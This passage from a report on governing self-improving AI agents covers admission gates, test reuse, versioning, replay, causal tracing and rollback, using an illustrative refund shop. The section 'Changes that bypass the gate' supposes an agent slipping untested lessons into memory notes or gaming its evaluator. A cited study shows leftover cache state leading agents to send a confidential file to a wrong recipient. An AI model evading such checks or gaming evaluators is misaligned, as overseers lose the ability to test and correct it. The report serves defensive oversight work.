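4. The code applies the conditions to a sample of other cases. If the rule matches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows the conditions and the check starts again, up to three times.
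5. The expert approves or rejects the rule, with a warning if unwanted matches remain.

In the shop, an expert might ask for split payments to be refunded to their original sources. The model might first draft a rule that applies to any order involving a gift card. The check would show that the rule also matches orders where the customer bought a gift card, so the model could narrow it to orders the customer paid for with one.

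This check is quick and repeatable when a rule has exact conditions, because code can determine whether the rule matches a case without running the agent. A rule written in ordinary language, like those in the self-healing harness, may affect any conversation, so the gate has to replay whole sessions and tolerate random variation.

The check shows which sample cases a rule matches before anyone approves it. Omran and colleagues claim that this guarantees the rule's correctness, but the check doesn't test whether the correction is right, and a sample can miss unusual cases. If an unwanted match occurs once in 500 cases, a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. The expert has to judge whether the correction is right, and the system has no shadow run or canary to catch her mistakes. Omran and colleagues tried the system only on invoices and give no figures on whether the agent's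 decisions improved.

The system changes the agent's output after the agent has finished, which works for an invoice nobody has paid yet. With a refund agent, the system would have to correct the decision before the payment is made.

### Changes that bypass the gate

An admission gate tests only the updates that reach it. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around their harness. An agent could change its later behaviour without a test by saving its lesson as an ordinary memory note. It could also learn to score well with the evaluator and pass the test without improving. The shop should therefore apply the gate to memory notes that affect payments, or have the payment system ignore those notes.

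A supplier can also change the model without telling the shop. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that companies write down what their application needs from a hosted model, group tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails them. In early trials with several model versions, tests aimed at specific risks found declines in performance that did not show up in overall scores. A company can block an update only if the supplier lets it stay on the old version. Otherwise the shop can run the tests every day, but it will learn about a change only after the change has reached customers.

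### Using the same test again and again

The more often a company updates its agent, the less it can trust a fixed set of test cases. Suppose the shop tries 50 drafts of a rule on its 200 split payments, and each draft would handle 90% of such payments correctly in the long run. Some drafts will do better on these cases by chance, and if their results varied independently, the best would score about 95% on average. The shop would choose that draft and wrongly expect it to keep doing better than the others.

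The problem becomes worse when the results guide the next draft. *VERSE* (2026) describes a program that revises an agent's harness. After each round, the program receives the harness's validation accuracy and a record of which validation tasks the last edit fixed or broke. The same tasks determine the final choice of harness, so its score can overstate how well it will do on new tasks. The study therefore also uses separate test tasks, including some in programming languages that the validation tasks don't cover.

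One remedy is to reveal less. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the agent only whether each update passed, and allowing for every possible sequence of such answers. After k decisions there are at most 2ᵏ sequences, so a simple version of the calculation replaces a with a/2ᵏ in the earlier formula:

n ≥ 2(k ln 2 + ln(1/a)) / e²

For a year of 150 updates, with e and a both 0.05, the shop would need about 86,000 cases, which it could reuse for every decision. If it drew fresh cases for each update and kept the same 5% limit on errors over the whole year, it would need about 6,400 per update, or 960,000 in total. The refund agent has enough conversations for either method, but the shop would struggle to establish the right answer in so many cases.

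These are worst-case figures. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* notes that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows. A shop with 700 cases could reasonably test drafts on them, keep a second set for testing only the final version, and replace part of each set every month.

Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing, about seven or eight of every 150 will pass. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) and Lonkar's procedure both divide a single error limit across the whole series, so later updates face a stricter test. In Lonkar's planning example, the hundredth update needs 2.7 times as many cases as the first.

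### How much time is left for review?

A manager who gets three updates a week has time to read the results of each one. An agent that writes its own rules can produce far more. The agents in the self-healing harness proposed an average of 144 rules per run, which would take a reviewer 36 hours to check at 15 minutes each. Cursor's training cycle takes five hours, so nobody could study each version before the next one arrived.

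Lonkar suggests sorting updates by risk before testing them. The shop could let the gate alone approve wording changes, but require a person's approval for anything that affects payments or access to customers' data. It must sort the updates before anyone sees the results, because staff who have seen a promising score might treat a risky update as a minor one.

Waiting for complaints also limits how many updates the shop can test. If a canary lasts two days and complaints take another two, each update needs four days, so the shop can test fewer than two a week in sequence. To test three a week, it would have to run canaries at the same time on separate groups of customers or combine several updates in one release. Separate groups would show each update's own effect but not how the updates work together, while a combined release wouldn't show which update had caused a problem.

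## Can a change in behaviour be traced to its cause and undone?

Even a careful team will eventually adopt an update that does harm. The team then has to work out which recent update caused the harm and reverse it without losing the others.

Suppose the refund agent refuses 10% of refund requests one week and 16% from the following Monday (all the shop's figures here are illustrative). Staff can see from the log of actions when refusals rose, but not why. The log would look the same if somebody had tightened a rule, if the agent had saved a misleading note, if a tool had started returning wrong dates, or if more customers were asking for refunds they weren't owed.

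A log of updates narrows down the possible causes. Suppose the harness merged the agent's memory notes on Sunday night, rule set 57 took effect at 9:00 on Monday, and a new version of the order lookup followed at 14:00. If refusals had already risen by noon, the new lookup can't have started the rise. The merged notes, the new rules and a change in customers' requests all remain possible.

### Versioning the whole agent

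To compare the two logs, the shop must know exactly which version of the agent took each action. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every recorded step identify the versions of the model, harness and tools, the safeguard settings, and a snapshot of the index the agent searches. The shop should also record its rules, memory notes and data.

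| Part | What to record | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint (saved version of the weights) | The shop deployed a retrained model |
| Harness | Code version and settings | The harness began to shorten conversations sooner |
| Prompt and rules | A fingerprint of the full text | Somebody edited one sentence |
| Memory | The notes that entered the prompt, and a copy of the store | The agent had a note in one conversation but not in another |
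| Tools | The version and description of each tool | The order lookup changed its date format |
| Retrieval policy | Search settings and a snapshot of the index | The search returned last year's returns policy |
| Safeguards | Limits, filters and approval rules | A filter began to block large refunds |
| Data | Training data, price lists and policy documents | A price list contained an error |

The shop can list the combination once, in a manifest, and add the manifest's 32-byte hash to each action's record instead of copying all this into every one. At 100,000 actions a day, the hashes take up 3.2 megabytes a day. Yan and colleagues' paper is mostly a proposal, and their prototype covers only updates to a model's weights.

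Separate histories for each file aren't enough, because the same memory files can produce a different prompt under a different harness (*Memorix*, 2026). The time of a release can also mislead, because an agent already at work may carry on with the old version. A conversation that began at 8:50 might still follow rule set 56 at 9:20. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme for versioning prompts, tools, memory and agents, which therefore treats publishing a version and putting it to use as separate events.

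If the shop rents its model, it can fill in the first row of the table only with the name and version that the provider reports. That may not be enough, because the provider can send a request to a different model without notice, as *NovaFabric* warns.

### Rebuilding the agent from its log

Many systems store an agent's current state in one place and write a log beside it, and the two can disagree. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, uses event sourcing instead. The log is the only authoritative record, and software calculates the current state from it, much as a bank can calculate a balance from a list of transactions. If eₙ is the latest event and Sₙ is the state after it, then:

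Sₙ = apply(eₙ, Sₙ₋₁)

| Event | Rule set after it | Stored notes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop adopts rule set 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 2. The agent saves a note that a customer prefers store credit | 56 | 1 |
| 3. A manager reports too many late claims | 56 | 1 |
| 4. The shop adopts rule set 57 because of event 3 | 57 | 1 |

Applying only events 1 to 3 rebuilds the agent as it was just before the new rules. In Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, each event has an identifier, a type, a time, its content, the component that produced it and the earlier event that triggered it, if any. Changes to the agent's rules go into the same log as its tool calls, so if an agent rewrites one of its own rules, the shop can rebuild the agent as it was before that change.

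ActiveGraph replays a run by going through its logged events again. For each model or tool call, it uses the stored response, which it finds by a hash of the whole request. A strict replay also reruns the agent's ordinary code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This exposes code that depends on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

A fork copies the log up to a chosen event, makes a change, and continues the run live from there. To try a different rule at step 150 of a 200-step run, the shop pays for new model calls only from that step on.

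Nakajima demonstrates the system with an example that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Running it again gives an identical log, as expected, because the example uses stored responses throughout. More usefully, a reader can trace a claim in the final memos back to the model call that produced it.

The paper doesn't test whether any of this makes an agent better at its work, and it presents self-improvement only as a possible use. It also leaves open what happens when several computers write to the same log. Every replay starts from the first event because ActiveGraph can't yet start from a saved snapshot. If the shop kept one log for the whole agent, that log would hold at least a million events after ten days.

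### Replaying an answer or asking again

A replay shows what the agent did but not whether it would do it again, because the software reads a stored answer instead of querying the model. If the agent refused a valid claim for damaged headphones, every replay will end in the same refusal. To see how often the agent makes this mistake, the shop can send the same prompt to the model 100 times. Six refusals would mean that the agent usually handles this claim correctly, but 95 would mean that something in the prompt or the model is probably wrong.

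Rerunning requires the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn, but the shop can replay stored answers for as long as it keeps them. Yan and colleagues therefore want records to show whether a company can repeat each step exactly, approximately or not at all. The shop could repeat an order lookup exactly on a saved copy of the database and a model call approximately, but it can't replay a customer's reply to a question the agent never asked.

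This variation also makes a single fork hard to interpret. If the agent refuses a request 30% of the time under both the old and the new rules, one run under each will end differently 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The shop would therefore need many runs with each version before it could attribute a difference to the change, even though Nakajima presents forks as a cheap way to evaluate proposed changes.

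### From the live version to the cause

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that "provenance is not causal attribution". They retrained a simulated robot's skills while keeping the part that chose between skills fixed, so they knew which version had produced each movement. But this didn't show whether a new version had caused a change in performance, because chance and the robot's surroundings also affect performance. On one task, a single method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

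To establish a cause, the shop has to change one component, keep everything else the same and compare the results. It could rerun 1,000 stored refund requests on different combinations of the old and new parts:

| What the shop changes in last week's agent | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Only the rules | 11% |
| Only the memory | 10% |
| Only the order lookup | 10% |
| The rules and the memory | 16% |
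| All three | 16% |

Every row uses the same requests, so a change in customers can't explain the differences. A one-point gap could easily be chance, but a six-point gap is too large for that.

Two changes together caused the rise. Under rule set 57, the agent must apply the returns period in its notes. One of the merged notes gives a period of 14 days but no longer specifies that this applies only to sale items and that other items have 30 days. The agent therefore refuses valid claims only when it has both the new rule and the merged note. The shop would miss this if it only added each change separately to last week's agent. It should also start with this week's agent and reverse one change at a time. Reversing either the rules or the memory would bring refusals back to 10% or 11%.

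InfoQ reports that Anthropic used ablations, tests that remove part of a system and compare the results, to find the effect of its limit on the length of Claude Code's messages. Anthropic wrote that the limit had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged the robot's skills by adding random noise to the newly trained version in three of 13 training rounds. They repeated this with four random seeds, for a total of 12 faults. When they put every new version into use, the robot's reward fell by an average of 14.5% in the damaged rounds. They describe these tests as single-module interventions, but their setup adds noise to all the modules at once. The results are therefore good evidence that the damage caused the drop, but they can't show which module mattered.

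They also tested two defences. An admission gate rejected all 12 faults, but the researchers had made the faults large enough to almost guarantee this. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. An automatic rollback restored the previous version whenever reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 faults and raised no false alarms. The three it missed all came from one seed, where the drops were between 6% and 13.4%.

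The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. When the refund agent's refusals rise from 10% to 16% of requests, a relative increase of 60%, the share it grants falls from 90% to 84%, a relative drop of only 7%. A rollback set to trigger at a 15% relative change would trigger if it tracked refusals but not if it tracked granted requests.

### Restoring rules and memory

The shop can restore the old wording of a rule within minutes, but later updates may depend on the rule it removes. If rule set 58 refers to an exception introduced in 57, going back to 56 but keeping the additions from 58 could leave the agent with an instruction that refers to a missing exception. The shop should therefore test the restored combination as it would any other update. In Autogenesis, restoring a version also means correcting the version records and switching over the agents that use it. Zhang and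 colleagues demonstrated successful updates but not recovery from a faulty one.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's entire memory after every write. Restoring a snapshot brings back notes that the agent has since merged or overwritten, but it also removes every later note from use. If the shop discovered the faulty merge on Friday and restored Sunday's snapshot, the agent would lose five days of correct notes. At five megabytes each and 2,000 writes a day, full snapshots would also take up 10 gigabytes a day, unless the shop stored only the differences between them.

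The shop could keep the later notes by deleting only the faulty one. But as with a customer's erasure request, it would also have to trace and remove anything the agent had derived from that note, and then merge the original notes again.

Some undo functions restore less than users might expect. Su and colleagues note that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores a session but not data shared across the application or across a user's sessions. It also doesn't reverse changes in outside systems.

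### Removing one lesson from the weights

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between updates to an agent's notes and tools, updates to its architecture and updates to its weights. A lesson tends to affect more decisions, and to be harder to attribute or reverse, when it is stored in the architecture rather than in notes and tools, and more so when it is stored in the weights. They find that practical products tend to store lessons in parts that people can inspect and edit.

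The reason lies in how training works. After two rounds, the weights are:

θ₂ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the adjustments made in the first and second rounds. Subtracting Δ₁ to undo the first round leaves θ₀ + Δ₂, a combination that nobody has trained or tested, because training calculated Δ₂ for a model that already included Δ₁. Δ₁ also blends the effects of all the examples in its round, so the one bad lesson has no separate part to subtract. If the lesson were a written rule instead, the shop could delete it without changing the rest of the text.

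A more reliable method is to return to θ₀ and train again without the bad examples. That becomes expensive when a company updates its model often. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a fault discovered after a week could affect more than 30 later versions. Users would also have spent that week reacting to faulty versions, so the company couldn't simply reuse their feedback.

Restoring an older model also has a drawback. Qin and colleagues point out that its environment may have changed since it was trained. Restoring a refund model trained before the shop accepted gift cards, for example, might bring back the problem with split payments.

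### State left on the server

While a model processes a prompt, the server can store intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. This store is called the KV cache. If the application deletes a rejected step from the transcript but continues with the same cache, the deleted text can still influence the model.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, reports that leftover cache state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases with seven open models. In each case, an agent had to send a confidential file to an approved recipient. The agent first considered a step that named a different recipient, and the application rejected that step and deleted it from the transcript.

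The researchers then gave the model identical text in two conditions. The model sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache, and in none with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. When they replaced only the wrong recipient's name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared.

The 63 cases pair each of seven models with nine versions of the rejected text, so 25 in 63 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Two models made the mistake in all nine versions, one made it in six, one made it in only one, and three never made it. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

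The problem arises only when an application keeps using a server session's cache after rejecting a step. It doesn't affect caches that reuse results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't establish how commercial providers' internal caches work. A company that runs its own model can rebuild the cache, cut it back to the point before the rejected step, or restore an earlier copy. Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole prompt without using the earlier session if the provider hides its cache.

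### Payments and messages

Restoring every part of the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made. Once the agent has sent a customer €450, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effect of the old one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies a database technique called a saga, which splits a long task into small steps and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects.

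*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* sorts actions into those a company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

| Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a replacement product | Release it | Usually nothing |
| Issue a €40 voucher | Cancel it | The cost, if the customer has already spent it |
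| Refund €450 to a card | Ask the customer to repay it | The loss, if she refuses |
| Email one customer's details to another | Ask the recipient to delete the message | The recipient may have read it |

Like a crash, a rollback can lead the agent to pay the same refund twice. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a fixed identifier and have the payment system reject any identifier it has already processed. The rollback must also leave the list of completed payments intact. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation, such as taking back a refund, as a separate action that needs its own authorisation, because an agent allowed to issue refunds shouldn't automatically be able to reverse them.

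The shop also has to find everyone the faulty update affected. Ding and colleagues recommend linking each outside effect to the stored records that justified it, so that a company that discovers a bad record has a limited list of effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works they coded offer any form of rollback. The shop could do the same for refusals by listing those where the merged note was in the prompt and the claim was between 15 and 30 days old. Staff would still have to check each one, since the agent may have had another good reason to refuse.

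*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for an agent's whole task and reverse all the task's effects on request. How long those services should keep changes reversible is still an open question. In the meantime, a company can delay actions that are hard to undo. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding outside actions until they had been checked. If the shop held refunds above €200 for an hour and found a fault in that time, it would only have to cancel them.
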